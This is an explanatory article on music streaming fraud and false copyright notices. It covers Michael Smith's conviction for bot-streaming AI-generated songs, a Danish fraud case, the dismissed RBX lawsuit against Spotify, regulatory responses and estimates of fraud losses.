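Proving harm is difficult too. Viral DRM, which enforces copyright in videos of extreme weather, won eight default judgments in March 2025, some of them over false counter-notifications. It had asked for $2,500 to $12,500 in each case. The court awarded $1 for each false counter-notification because none had led YouTube to put the videos back up. Goldman (2025), in *Viral DRM Awarded Damages for Its 512(f) Claims, But At What Cost?*, puts the total at $16 and writes that plaintiffs usually win these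 cases only when the defendant doesn't show up.

Some awards are larger. Automattic and a blogger, Oliver Hotham, sued a group called Straight Pride UK over a takedown notice against Hotham's blog, and they too won by default. Finnegan, a law firm, reports that the court awarded $960 for Hotham's time, $1,860 for the time of Automattic's staff and $22,264 for legal fees. Legal fees therefore made up almost nine-tenths of the award. A blogger suing without a company's help would have to risk that money first, with no guarantee that the defendant could ever pay.

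Many victims don't know whom to sue. Google told Investigate Europe that it generally tells only law enforcement who sent a false notice. Falsely claiming authority to act for the copyright owner is also perjury, but Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute told Waugh she knew of no prosecution over a notice aimed at journalists.

### Europe's rule on repeat abusers

Under Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform must warn anyone who frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" notices, then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. Nobody has to sue or prove a financial loss for this to happen. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their notices were unfounded, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what they intended.

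This rule is well suited to a sender like Enforcity, which uses its own name and gets nearly everything wrong. It is much less effective against people like Brady or Nguyen, who can open another account after each suspension. The rule applies to online platforms, though small companies are mostly exempt. The act treats search engines separately, so the rule doesn't directly cover the notices that led Google to remove Investigate Europe's partners from its results.

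### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a similar notice system for realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. It would give singers such as Emily Portman a federal right over replicas of their voices, which copyright doesn't provide, and let them demand that platforms remove the replicas. Its sponsors reintroduced it in both chambers in April 2025, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing the next month, but neither chamber had voted on it by the end of 2025. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

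The record labels' trade body, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and YouTube support the bill. They argue that performers in every state need a quick way to remove fakes, because state laws differ. EFF opposes it, partly because platforms would need filters to keep removed material from coming back. EFF expects those filters to catch lawful parody and commentary, as copyright filters already do.

A platform can't tell from a recording whether the singer agreed to it, so someone could pose as the singer and send a false notice, much as Minor posed as a representative of Bungie. The bill tries to deter this with a minimum penalty for knowingly false notices. Victims wouldn't have to prove a loss, as they do under section 512(f), but they would still have to find the sender and prove that the sender knew the notice was false.

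## How did Michael Smith collect $8 million with AI songs and bots?

Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, opened thousands of accounts on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music and used software to play his own songs on them day and night. An AI music company supplied hundreds of thousands of songs, which let him spread the plays across so many tracks that none stood out. Unlike MediaMuv, which had stolen recordings that already had listeners, Smith faked his listeners, so it hardly mattered what the songs were.

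The fullest account is the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), which a New York grand jury returned in September 2024. Smith has since pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The indictment also describes several unnamed helpers, but no court has tested the allegations about them.

### How he built a fake audience

Smith bought email addresses in bulk, often in invented names, and used them to sign up for the streaming services. This took so much typing that he paid people in the United States and abroad to do it. In May 2017, he told one helper to "make up names and addresses" and added that everyone had to be over 18.

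Smith usually chose family plans, which cost less per person than individual ones. To make the families look unrelated, he paid with debit cards from a Manhattan company that supplied businesses with cards for their employees. He gave the company dozens of false names and said they belonged to his staff. Between about 2020 and 2023, he put $1.3 million of his royalties onto those cards.

Smith ran the accounts on rented cloud computers, several at a time in separate browser tabs. Small scripts called macros kept the music playing. He used virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from, to hide that he was running everything from his home.

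### What the accounts earned

On October 20, 2017, Smith emailed himself a calculation of what the operation could earn:

- 52 cloud accounts × 20 streaming accounts = 1,040 streaming accounts
- 1,040 accounts × 636 plays a day = 661,440 plays a day
- 661,440 plays × half a cent = $3,307.20 a day
- $3,307.20 × 365 days = $1,207,128 a year

An account that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one about every two and a quarter minutes, around the clock. At half a cent a play, it brings in about $95 a month. Each account cost Smith far less than that. His card spending averaged about $27,000 a month, or $2.70 an account if he had 10,000 accounts and $9 if he had 3,000. His profit came out of the pro-rata pool, so everyone else with music on the service was paid less.

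Smith made this estimate in 2017, a year before he streamed any AI music, and not at the peak of the scheme, as Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports. The operation later grew much larger. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) gives a Justice Department figure for April 2023, when his tracks drew 80.9 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music. Taylor Swift's entire catalogue drew 9.3 million. The comparison covers only family plans, the type of subscription Smith preferred to buy, so it doesn't show that he was more popular than Swift on YouTube Music or across all services. But his plays that month averaged about 2.7 million a day on one service, four times his 2017 estimate.

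The growth also explains why accounts of the case give different numbers of bots. The 1,040 comes from the 2017 email. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) gives the later maximum of 10,000, which matches the number of active accounts in the indictment. The indictment also gives "over a thousand" as the number streaming simultaneously. These figures can all be right, because an active account need not be streaming at any given moment. At 636 plays a day per account, however, the YouTube Music total for April 2023 would have taken about 4,200 accounts, so Smith either had far more than a thousand running by then or had them skip through songs more quickly.

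### Why he needed so many songs

Smith found that his own small catalogue was a problem. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in May 2019. The table shows the 661,440 daily plays in his estimate divided among different numbers of songs.

| Songs | Plays per song per day |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13,229 |
| 1,000 | 661 |
| 10,000 | 66 |
| 200,000 | 3 |

Smith could earn the same $3,307 a day with less risk of detection by spreading the plays across many songs. An unknown song with 13,000 plays a day would look suspicious, but one with three would look like thousands of other obscure recordings.

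Before using AI songs, Smith streamed a music publicist's catalogue, then tried to sell fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties. Neither gave him enough songs. On October 4, 2018, he told two associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". In December he wrote that they had to get songs quickly to work around "the anti fraud policies these guys are all using now".

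Prosecutors overstated how thinly Smith spread the plays. In their example, a billion fake plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would give each song only "a couple" of plays, but with 50,000 songs, each would get 20,000. In February 2024, Smith claimed more than 4 billion plays since 2019. If he had 400,000 songs, each averaged about 10,000 plays, or roughly five a day, which would still have been easy to overlook.

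### Where the AI songs came from

According to the indictment, Smith began working in 2018 with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter. They tried the first AI songs that October. The promoter called the early plays a "proof of concept" and wrote "we've proved the model works" after the songs had drawn hundreds of thousands of plays.

Smith and the company signed a contract on February 1, 2019. The company would supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, and Smith would own all the rights. In return he would pay $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' streaming revenue, whichever was greater. "This is not 'music,' it's 'instant music' ;)," the executive wrote about the songs in March.

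The files arrived with random strings of letters and numbers for names, so Smith randomly generated song titles and artist names that were meant to look as if people had made them up. The songs included "Zygotic Washstands" and "Zyme Bedewing", and the artists included Calm Baseball, Calorie Event and Camel Edible. The full list would have looked odd, but a listener or reviewer who came across just one of the names might have taken it for an experimental band.

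By June 5, 2019, Smith was reporting 88 million total plays and about $110,000 a month, close to the $99,216 he had predicted in 2017. He asked for another 10,000 songs so he could "spread this out more". According to the indictment, the executive and the promoter were each getting 10% of the proceeds.

Prosecutors did not name either person, and Music Business Worldwide reported after Smith's plea that the legal status of his alleged co-conspirators had not been made public. According to Novaknown, Billboard found that hundreds of Smith's songs listed Alex Mitchell, the chief executive of the music generator Boomy, as a co-writer. Mitchell said he was "shocked". Prosecutors have not charged him, and a writing credit doesn't show that he knew about the bots.

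### Five years of warnings

Smith received his first warning before he began using AI songs. On March 6, 2018, a distributor in Manhattan told him that one of his songs fit a pattern usually linked to streaming abuse. He asked the company to release it anyway, writing, "We have no intentions of committing streaming fraud." That October, the distributor told him that several stores had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. Smith called this "absolutely wrong and crazy!" and asked how to appeal.

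In March 2019 a streaming service told another of Smith's distributors that it believed he had committed fraud. Smith said he had done nothing to inflate the plays on his "two albums". He wrote to the service directly, accused it of slander, demanded to see its evidence and asked for his music back. He also said he had hired promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. This excuse was useful because musicians sometimes pay a promoter without knowing that it uses bots.

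The MLC, which handles songwriters' mechanical royalties, halted Michael Smith's payments in March and April 2023 and confronted him. His representatives denied that he had manipulated any plays or used AI. "Mike is the 'human' author!" one of them wrote. On April 27 a representative told the MLC that they had "clearly demonstrated" this. Smith's tracks drew 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music family plans that month.

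The MLC acted more than a year before prosecutors charged Smith, and after his plea it said it had "identified the fraud early". But distributors and a streaming service had raised the alarm four or five years before the MLC acted, and the MLC had been collecting royalties for more than two years when it did.

### Why did the payments continue?

Novaknown is broadly right that the streaming services kept paying Smith for years after the first warnings, but this is unfair to the service that acted in 2019. Smith's complaint to that service shows that it had taken down his music and withheld money. Even so, three months later he was making $110,000 a month.

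One likely reason is that the early warnings concerned a small part of his music. The March 2018 warning was about one song, and Smith's reply in 2019 mentioned two albums. By then he was releasing AI songs under many invented artist names, and a company that removed his albums might not have connected him to Calm Baseball. The distributor or the service could have looked for other artists who shared his payment details, but the indictment doesn't show that either did.

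Smith could also switch distributors, and he used at least three during the scheme. On March 3, 2023, five years after the first warning, he promised one of them, in Florida, that he wouldn't use bots. A distributor that knew his history should have been reluctant to accept that promise, but the indictment gives no sign that this one knew.

The MLC's decision had a limited effect because the MLC handles only one of the royalties on each play. Smith owned both the compositions and the recordings, so distributors were still paying him for the recordings.

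The streaming services had less to lose than the musicians did, because the royalty pool stayed the same size and Smith paid for his subscriptions. They therefore had less reason to investigate, though this doesn't prove that anyone knowingly ignored the fraud.

Novaknown also argues that Smith learned from the warnings how to avoid detection. The timing partly supports this, since he sent the email asking for "a TON of content" in the same month as the distributor's second warning. But the indictment doesn't give the warning's exact date, so the email may have come first. His December complaint about anti-fraud policies is better evidence that he was adapting to the companies' checks.

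### Did he take $8 million, $10 million or $12 million?

The three figures in the case measure different things. Prosecutors alleged more than $10 million in the indictment. Smith claimed $12 million in a February 2024 email boasting about his music's success. In his plea agreement, he accepted the forfeiture of $8,091,843.64, according to Stereogum.

The last figure is the safest because both sides agreed to it. But plea agreements are negotiated, so it may not include everything he received. Smith may have exaggerated when he claimed $12 million, or counted royalties that companies withheld.

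His boast gives a rough check on the half-cent estimate. If 4 billion plays produced $12 million, each play earned about 0.3 cents. At that rate, an account playing 636 songs a day would bring in $57 a month, still several times what the account cost.

None of these totals is his profit. He spent $1.3 million of the royalties on the debit cards, and he also paid for cloud computers, email addresses, data entry and songs.

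### The plea and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Smith with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. Each charge carried up to 20 years in prison. He first pleaded not guilty and was released on $500,000 bail. On March 19, 2026, he pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count with a maximum sentence of five years.

According to Complex, the plea agreement anticipated a sentence of 46 to 57 months. Prosecutors asked for at least 46. On October 6, 2026, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The two men behind MediaMuv, who took almost three times as much money, had received 70 and 46 months.

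*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) describes Smith's tearful apology in court. "I broke the law, I lied, I cut corners," he said. He hoped to work in audio production after prison to repay the $8 million. He owes that money to the US government under a forfeiture order, which doesn't by itself return anything to the musicians who lost it.

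### Were musicians really harmed?

Smith's lawyers asked for no prison time. In their sentencing letter, which Novaknown quotes, they called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and said no single musician had lost enough money to matter. They also said that others in the business, including major labels and publishers, had used artificial streaming, and that the court should not punish one man for the "ills of an industry".

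The lawyers were probably right that each musician lost very little. Smith's $8.1 million over about seven years averages less than $1.2 million a year. If the royalty pools he took it from paid out $10 billion a year, a musician who earned $10,000 a year from them would have lost about $1.16 annually, which is too little to notice, let alone sue over.

But this argument would excuse almost any theft from a royalty pool. The total loss is the same whether one musician loses $8 million or millions of people lose a few dollars each, and spreading it out mainly makes complaints less likely. Koeltl rejected the idea that nobody was hurt, saying that "the victims are the artists."

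Prosecutors emphasized how long the fraud lasted and how often Smith lied about it. Prosecutor Nicholas Chiuchiolo told the judge that Smith "knew from the very beginning that what he was doing was wrong". The Recording Industry Association of America said the money came "from the pockets of real artists, songwriters and their label partners".

The two sides also disagreed about whether prison would deter other people. The defence said the "enormous media attention" had already deterred them. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that fraudsters saw little legal risk. Smith's history supports the alliance, since companies had accused him of fraud at least three times by the spring of 2019 but he faced no criminal charge until September 2024. Publicity about his conviction might deter someone considering the same scheme, but it would probably be a weaker deterrent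 if he had avoided prison.

### What AI contributed

Smith used AI to get songs, then collected royalties by having bots play them. His hundreds of thousands of tracks, by artists like Camel Edible, would have earned almost nothing if he had waited for people to play them. The bots were macros, ordinary scripts that he was already running in 2017. In a separate case, a Danish court convicted a man over bot plays on just 689 tracks.

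The AI songs still made a large difference. Smith kept attracting warnings when he used his own catalogue. If his claim of 4 billion plays is accurate, he averaged about 2.1 million a day with AI songs between 2019 and early 2024, compared with the 661,440 a day he had estimated in 2017. He might eventually have found enough human music, but his first two attempts had failed, and any musicians who supplied it would have wanted a share and might have asked questions.

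The technology didn't have to be very good, because the bots would have played any song. US Attorney Jamie McDonald said Smith "exploited super intelligence technology", which is an exaggerated description of a song generator from 2018. The AI company's executive didn't tell Smith until August 2020 that it could also generate vocals, in an email that also said the songs had become 10 to 20 times better. Prosecutors argued that such improvements made the scheme harder to detect. Better songs would have helped if a reviewer at a streaming service played one, or if Smith had to convince someone that he had written them himself.

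Songs have become much cheaper since then. Smith's songs cost between 20 cents and $2 each under the contract's minimum payment, and more once the 15% share exceeded $2,000. At Suno's 2025 prices, someone could generate 200,000 songs for $3,000 to $4,000 without a music executive or a promoter. A scheme of this size would still need accounts, payment cards and computers, which would cost far more than the songs.

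A huge catalogue also risks attracting suspicion, even if each song looks ordinary. The MLC asked how Smith could produce so much music so quickly. At the contract's upper limit of 10,000 songs a month, he would have had to write and record more than 300 a day. In March 2023, one of his representatives assured the MLC that another representative had already answered the question.

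## What have other courts and governments done about streaming fraud?

A Danish court convicted a man in March 2024 of faking plays of his own music, two and a half years before a New York judge sentenced Michael Smith. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a rapper's lawsuit against Spotify over other people's fake plays because the rapper had not shown that the company had a duty to protect him from bots. The US Copyright Office is now gathering evidence for Congress, which could create such a duty.

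### How a Danish music executive faked his listeners

The convicted man, whom the Danish press did not name, had a long career in the music business and had provided distribution services to a Danish label. According to CMU's *Prison sentence for unnamed Danish music executive* (2024), he may have been the first person anywhere to be sentenced to prison for music streaming fraud.

He released 689 tracks as his own on streaming services including Spotify, Apple Music and Tidal, then created accounts to play them. Thirty-seven of the tracks were edited copies of other musicians' recordings. Prosecutors charged him with data fraud for the fake plays and copyright infringement for the copies. They said he received more than 4.5 million Danish kroner (about $640,000) in royalties.

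The copies helped to expose him. A member of the folk group Trias came across one of the band's songs on Tidal, shortened and at a different tempo. Another artist found his music under a different name and contacted the man about it. In 2017 someone also told the Danish Rights Alliance, which enforces copyright for musicians and labels, about unusual listening on several services. The alliance investigated, contacted Spotify, and reported the case to the authorities in 2018.

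The case "did not, as far as we know, involve AI-generated music", according to the Danish Rights Alliance's *High Court Increases Sentence in Streaming Fraud Case* (2025). AI songs would have made one of these discoveries less likely, because no folk singer would have recognized a generated track as her own, but they would not have hidden the strange listening patterns.

With only 689 tracks, the Danish man had to play each one often enough for it to stand out. A much larger catalogue might have prevented that. An appeal court later put his proceeds at 3.5 million kroner or more, which is about $700 a track. If Smith had 200,000 songs, his $8.1 million comes to about $40 each.

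### How could anyone tell that the plays were fake?

The man's income stood out most. For a time he was the 46th highest-earning musician in Denmark, ranked near performers most Danes would know. Yet he earned money only from streaming, and nobody had promoted his music or played it on radio or television, according to the Danish Rights Alliance's *Dane Sentenced to 1,5 years in prison in Historic Streaming Fraud Case* (2024).

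High earnings alone don't prove fraud, since a song can become popular online without radio play. The stronger evidence was that a very small number of users accounted for the plays on some tracks, which went from none to 8,000 within a day or two. A real hit with 8,000 plays would normally have hundreds or thousands of listeners.

Spotify's data also included one user who played the same playlist nearly 600 times a day for three days. That leaves less than two and a half minutes per play, barely enough time to finish one song at normal speed, so the account must have skipped through tracks or played several at once.

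One widely reported figure is probably wrong. Wired reported that people or bots played 244 of the tracks 5.5 million times in a week, mostly from 20 accounts. CMU calculated that each account would have needed about 39,000 plays a day, or 27 a minute. The Danish music magazine Gaffa instead reported about 36,000 plays in a week by 20 users, or about 257 a day each, which a person could just reach by playing three-minute songs for 13 hours a day.

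CMU made its own estimate of the number of plays from the man's earnings. If he used 69 accounts, as Gaffa reported, and earned about £500,000 over six years, each account would have played roughly 700 to 750 tracks a day. That is close to the 636 a day that Smith planned for each of his accounts in 2017. CMU's estimate depends on a rough royalty rate, but it is much easier to reconcile with the man's income than 5.5 million plays a week.

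Prosecutors also had to connect the fake plays to the man. He admitted in court that the plays came from accounts he had created, so he could hardly blame a promoter, as Smith had tried to do.

### The sentence and the appeal

In March 2024 the court in Aarhus sentenced the man to 18 months in prison but required him to serve only three. He appealed, and in February 2025 the Western High Court upheld his conviction and raised both the sentence and the amount it took from him.

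| | Aarhus court, March 2024 | Western High Court, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties obtained by fraud | At least DKK 2 million | At least DKK 3.5 million |
| Prison sentence | 18 months | 24 months |
| Time he must serve | 3 months | 3 months |
| Confiscated from him | DKK 1 million | DKK 1.5 million |
| Confiscated from his company | DKK 1 million | DKK 2 million |
| Fine for his company | DKK 200,000 | DKK 300,000 |

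The longer sentence did not increase the time he must spend in prison, but the financial penalties changed more. The High Court confiscated the whole 3.5 million kroner (about $500,000) in addition to imposing the fine. Both courts gave only a minimum figure for the proceeds, and both figures were below the 4.5 million kroner that prosecutors had alleged.

CMU's *Danish High Court increases streaming fraudster's sentence after appeal review* (2025) notes that the man could still ask for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court and would not serve time until he had exhausted his appeals.

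The fake plays began in 2013, but the trial did not open until February 2024, almost six years after the Danish Rights Alliance reported the man. The alliance had warned in *Music Streaming Fraud Worth Millions* (2024) that a long delay could lead to a lighter sentence. Both courts made the state pay half of the legal costs because of the delay.

The musicians who lost money are still in a worse position than the state. The High Court declined to consider their compensation claims, leaving them to pursue the money in a separate civil lawsuit. Maria Fredenslund, who runs the alliance, said she feared that in practice "obtaining restitution is not a real possibility for rights holders". Her concern is reasonable, because few musicians lose enough from a shared royalty pool to justify hiring a lawyer.

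### Companies that sell fake plays

The Danish man and Smith ran their own accounts, but a musician can also buy plays by the thousand. CMU describes sellers who promise "organic growth" and tell customers that a few thousand plays will get a service's recommendation software to promote a song. Many buyers therefore want to look popular and may not expect to earn back what they spend.

Cooke notes that regulators and industry groups have also taken legal action against companies that sell fake streams. Closing one seller could stop many small frauds without anyone having to pursue each musician who bought from it, but it would do little to stop people who write their own scripts to generate streams.

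That limits what such cases can achieve, if CMU's industry sources are right. They said that fraud started by musicians was a tiny part of the problem, and that most fake streaming was a large-scale attempt to take money from the royalty pool. Some of those larger operations may also hire sellers, but CMU's sources gave no figures.

CMU's sources also said that hackers steal the passwords of real subscribers, or break into poorly secured home routers, and use the subscribers' accounts to play chosen tracks. This would make prosecutions harder than in Denmark, where the accounts led back to the man who had created them. Because a hijacked account belongs to an innocent listener, investigators would have to trace the login or follow the royalties instead.

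The royalties pass through a distributor, which may not want to help stop the fraud. CMU learned of one small distributor that was warned about large-scale fake streaming by its customers. The distributor then apparently offered to protect the fraudsters' music in return for a share of the money. It has since gone out of business.

### Can musicians sue the streaming service instead?

A musician who sues Spotify doesn't have to find the person behind the bots, which is the hardest part of a criminal case. Spotify is easy to locate and has enough money to pay damages. But the musician has to show that Spotify was legally responsible for stopping somebody else's fraud.

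In November 2025, Eric Dwayne Collins, a California rapper who performs as RBX, sued Spotify in a proposed class action on behalf of himself and other rights holders. He alleged that bots produced billions of fake plays every month and that the company's defences were ineffective and inconsistent. He said every fake play reduced his share of the royalty pool.

Collins's main example was the rapper Drake, whom he did not sue or accuse of wrongdoing. RAIN News' *Class action vs. Spotify dismissed by judge* reports that Drake's music had 37 billion plays between January 2022 and September 2025, and that Collins linked more than 250,000 fake plays to a bot farm in Turkey. Those 250,000 are less than 0.001% of the total. They may be evidence of a wider problem, but they don't show that billions of Drake's plays were fake.

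Spotify replied that fake plays were an industry-wide problem, that it gained nothing from them, and that its systems for fighting them were among the best, according to Paste's *Spotify bot-farming lawsuit gets dismissed by California judge*. In court, its lawyers argued more narrowly that even if the plays were fake, Spotify had no legal duty to protect Collins from the people who made them.

Judge Josephine Staton agreed and dismissed the case on June 22, 2026. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not decide how many plays were fake or how well Spotify detects them. The table sets out her reasons in *Eric Dwayne Collins v. Spotify USA, Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2026).

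| Collins's argument | What he had to show | Why the judge rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify was negligent because it had a special relationship with musicians | Musicians depend on Spotify for protection, and Spotify has far more control over the danger | They do business together for mutual profit, and Spotify's greater control is not enough |
| Spotify was negligent because it had a special relationship with the bots | Spotify can control what the bots do | Letting people open accounts, and trying to catch cheats, does not amount to control |
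| Spotify misled people about its efforts | Its statements were false or misleading, and Collins relied on them | Spotify can devote "significant engineering resources" to the problem and still fail, and Collins did not show that he had relied on its statements |
| Spotify's policies were unfair | The harm to Collins outweighs Spotify's reasons for the policies | He did not plausibly allege that it does |

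The main dispute was over the first argument. In California, a company generally has no duty to protect one person from another, but there are exceptions for relationships such as landlord and tenant or school and student. Collins compared Spotify to a bank, which must handle its depositors' transactions with reasonable care. He also cited a case against Accellion, a file-transfer company, over a data breach that exposed personal information.

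Staton found that Spotify had not taken on the role of protecting musicians, who put their songs there to make money. Banks and file-transfer companies, by contrast, exist largely to keep other people's property or information safe. She accepted that Spotify was better able to deal with fake plays, but said this was normal for an online platform. The comparison still has some merit, since Spotify holds the listening data and calculates the payments.

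If a service's attempts to catch bots proved that it controlled them, a service that did nothing might be safer from lawsuits than one that tried. Her view of the second argument also avoids this awkward result.

The ruling leaves other legal claims open. It is one trial court's reading of California law, and Collins did not sue for breach of contract. A label or distributor with a Spotify contract might be able to argue that the company must count plays accurately. Collins's lawyer also suggested at the hearing that Spotify had voluntarily taken on a duty by promising to fight fraud. Staton did not consider this idea because the lawyer had not developed it or included it in the written arguments.

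### RBX's second attempt

Staton let Collins rewrite his negligence claim, and three weeks later Collins filed his *First Amended Complaint* (Collins, 2026). It puts more weight on the accusation that Spotify enforces its rules selectively. Collins says Spotify "intentionally ignores fraud committed by certain 'A-List' artists" while other musicians lose money. He estimates that fake plays diverted at least $600 million over nearly four years.

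That is about $150 million a year, or under 2% of the more than $9 billion that he says Spotify paid out in 2023. A musician who should have earned $10,000 would have lost less than $200. Collins hopes to represent more than 100,000 rights holders, so even small individual losses could add up to a large claim.

Collins also gives more detail about how musicians depend on Spotify. He says promoters and labels look at its play counts when they choose whom to book or sign, and that a song with more plays is more likely to reach a popular playlist. He quotes Spotify telling musicians that a fan base on its service is "an engine for your entire career". This seems meant to answer Staton's finding that the two sides simply did business with each other. But she was looking for dependence on Spotify for protection, which doesn't follow from depending on it for income.

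Collins says Spotify has a reason to tolerate fraud, because bots increase the number of users it can report to investors and advertisers. Spotify has told investors that fake accounts may sometimes inflate that number. The effect is probably small. At Smith's planned rate of 636 plays per account per day, generating 3 billion plays a month would take about 157,000 bot accounts, or 0.02% of the 696 million monthly users Spotify reported in mid-2025. At a less suspicious 30 plays a day, it would take 3.3 million accounts, or about 0.5%.

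Spotify could also earn some money by selling advertisements that only bots hear. Neither incentive proves that it deliberately ignored fake plays. To support his accusation, Collins would need something like internal messages, or data showing that Spotify removed fake plays from obscure artists' songs but left similar ones on famous artists' songs.

### What the US Copyright Office is asking

Congress could settle the question of duty by passing a law. On May 21, 2026, Representative Fitzgerald wrote to the Copyright Office about streaming fraud, asking for the evidence Congress would need. On October 7 the office published a notice of inquiry, a formal request for information from the public.

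Houghton (2026), in *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*, describes Smith's case as the catalyst for the inquiry, since the notice came out the day after he was sentenced. The sentencing can't have prompted the inquiry, because Fitzgerald's letter was already more than four months old, but Smith's guilty plea in March may have.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Music Streaming Fraud* says that services, distributors, collecting societies and law enforcement have all tried to prevent this fraud, "with varying degrees of success". The office is asking for information about:

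- how common streaming fraud is on different services, and how it affects the music industry;
- what contributes to it, including the part that AI-generated music plays;
- which methods people use to deter it, and how well they work;
- what voluntary measures, regulations or new laws might help.

It names several kinds of fraud, including bot farms, paid clickers, hijacked accounts and "playlist stuffing". The answers could be especially useful for learning how often the fraud involves AI, which can't be judged from two convictions. Smith used hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, while the Danish man apparently used none.

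Houghton adds that the office wants ideas for recovering stolen royalties and permanently banning offenders. A ban would be hard to enforce now because someone like Smith can move to another distributor and invent new artists. To enforce one, distributors would have to check their customers' identities and tell one another whom they had banned. Both steps would cost money, and a mistaken entry on a shared list could shut an honest musician out of every service.

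A legal duty to stop fake plays would carry a similar risk. If services had to compensate musicians for every fake play they missed, they would have good reason to withhold royalties whenever listening looked unusual. Some of that money would belong to musicians whose songs had suddenly become popular.

The office's inquiry can give Congress better information, but it cannot impose a general duty of this kind on streaming services. Congress would have to decide whether to act. First comments were due November 23, 2026, and replies are due December 21.

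## How much royalty money does streaming fraud take, and how much of the fraud uses AI?

Nobody knows how much money streaming fraud takes. Published figures for fake plays range from under 0.5% of listening on Apple Music to at least 10% worldwide. The best-known estimate of the money, $2 billion to $3 billion a year, seems to assume that services pay for every fake play. The evidence on AI is better, at least for Deezer, a French streaming service with its own AI detector. At most about a third of the fake plays it caught in 2025 were of music it had identified as fully AI-generated.

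### What French researchers found

In 2021 the French culture minister asked the Centre national de la musique (CNM), a public body for the music business, to study fake plays. CNM's *Stream manipulation* (2023) reports the share of 2021 plays in France that three services judged fake: 1.14% at Spotify, 1.6% at Qobuz and 2.6% at Deezer. Apple Music, YouTube and Amazon Music were unable or unwilling to provide the data.

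CNM warns against comparing the three percentages, because each service counted differently. Spotify looked for odd patterns on tracks and albums. Deezer looked at users, and when its software flagged one as fraudulent, it removed everything that user had played that day. If a thief played 300 songs on a stolen account on a day when its owner played 30, Deezer would count all 330 plays as fake, while a service that looked only at the thief's tracks would count 300.

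More than 80% of the fake plays on Spotify and Deezer went to songs outside each service's 10,000 most popular. CNM's percentages imply that roughly 4% of plays of less popular songs on each service were fake, compared with 0.23% of plays in Spotify's top 10,000 and about 1% in Deezer's. Michael Smith also spread his plays over obscure songs. He preferred to buy family plans, the type of subscription that accounted for 54% of the fraud on Deezer.

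CNM's *Fake streams, real phenomenon* (2023) converts the percentages to between 1 billion and 3 billion fake plays in France. That includes only the plays the services caught, so any of Smith's plays they missed counted as real listening. CNM's president thought the true figure was much higher, according to The Brussels Times' *New study highlights extent of fake music streaming*. Detection can also overcount, since the software sometimes flags honest users.

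Music Business Worldwide calculated that the French rate would mean a loss of more than $500 million if it applied worldwide, as REDEF recounts. That figure requires a rate near the top of the 1% to 3% range, which gives $193 million to $579 million on 2023 streaming revenue of $19.3 billion. The calculation also assumes that France is typical, which CNM says it is not. More importantly, it counts plays the services had already caught. Spotify told CNM that it removes such plays and freezes the royalties, so fraudsters may never have received much of that money.

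### Where the 10% figure comes from

The most widely repeated estimate comes from Beatdapp, a company that sells fraud detection to streaming services. According to Class FM's *Fraud gangs 'stealing billions' from music industry via 'fake' streams*, Beatdapp estimates that at least 10% of plays are fake and that fraud takes $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Ten percent of 2023 streaming revenue is $1.93 billion, so the $2 billion figure looks like 10% of revenue, rounded up. For the loss to reach $3 billion, about 15.5% of plays would have to be fake.

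Beatdapp's *We find missing royalties & identify streaming fraud* attributes the percentage to streaming services (DSPs), which are Beatdapp's potential customers: "DSPs estimate that at least 10% of their streams are fraudulent." The sentence doesn't name any of the services, and their public figures are lower. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Beatdapp can sell more software if fraud is common and streaming services want musicians and advertisers to trust their numbers. Services may admit more to a vendor in private than they do in public, but an outsider can't check the claim without knowing which services gave the estimate or how they measured it.

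*How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) reports that Beatdapp's co-chief executive, Morgan Hayduk, has also estimated the losses from AI fraud, at "a billion dollars minimum". He started from Deezer's estimate that 18% of its daily uploads were AI-generated, and said every point of market share was worth "a couple hundred million" dollars.

A track earns royalties only when it is played, so AI music's share of uploads doesn't show its share of the market. According to the vendor Dynamoi, Deezer reported in September 2025 that AI music made up about 0.5% of plays and that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent. If the same were true of the whole $20 billion streaming market, the fraudulent plays would be worth up to about $70 million, even if no service removed any of them.

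### What the services report now

Apple's *Measuring Impact* puts manipulation on Apple Music at "well below 1%" of plays, and the distributor RouteNote reports that fraud accounts for less than 0.5% of listening there. Oliver Schusser, who runs the service, said it had withheld payment for as many as 2 billion fraudulent plays in 2025. Apple found about as many fake plays worldwide that year as CNM estimated for France alone in 2021, which may mean that Apple Music attracts less fraud than other services or that Apple misses more of it.

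Ross (2026), in *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*, uses a law firm's royalty calculator to value those streams at about $17 million, or 0.85 cents each. At the 0.3 cents implied by Smith's boast about his earnings, they would be worth $6 million. Apple says it kept this money from fraudsters, so it doesn't belong in a total of what musicians lost.

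Deezer reports that 8% of its plays were fraudulent in 2025, about three times its 2021 figure for France. Fraud may have grown, but Deezer may also have become better at finding it, and the newer figure may cover more countries.

Spotify's percentage for France is now five years old. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (July 2026) reported that the company had removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025. This count can't be converted into a share of plays, because many of the tracks may never have been played.

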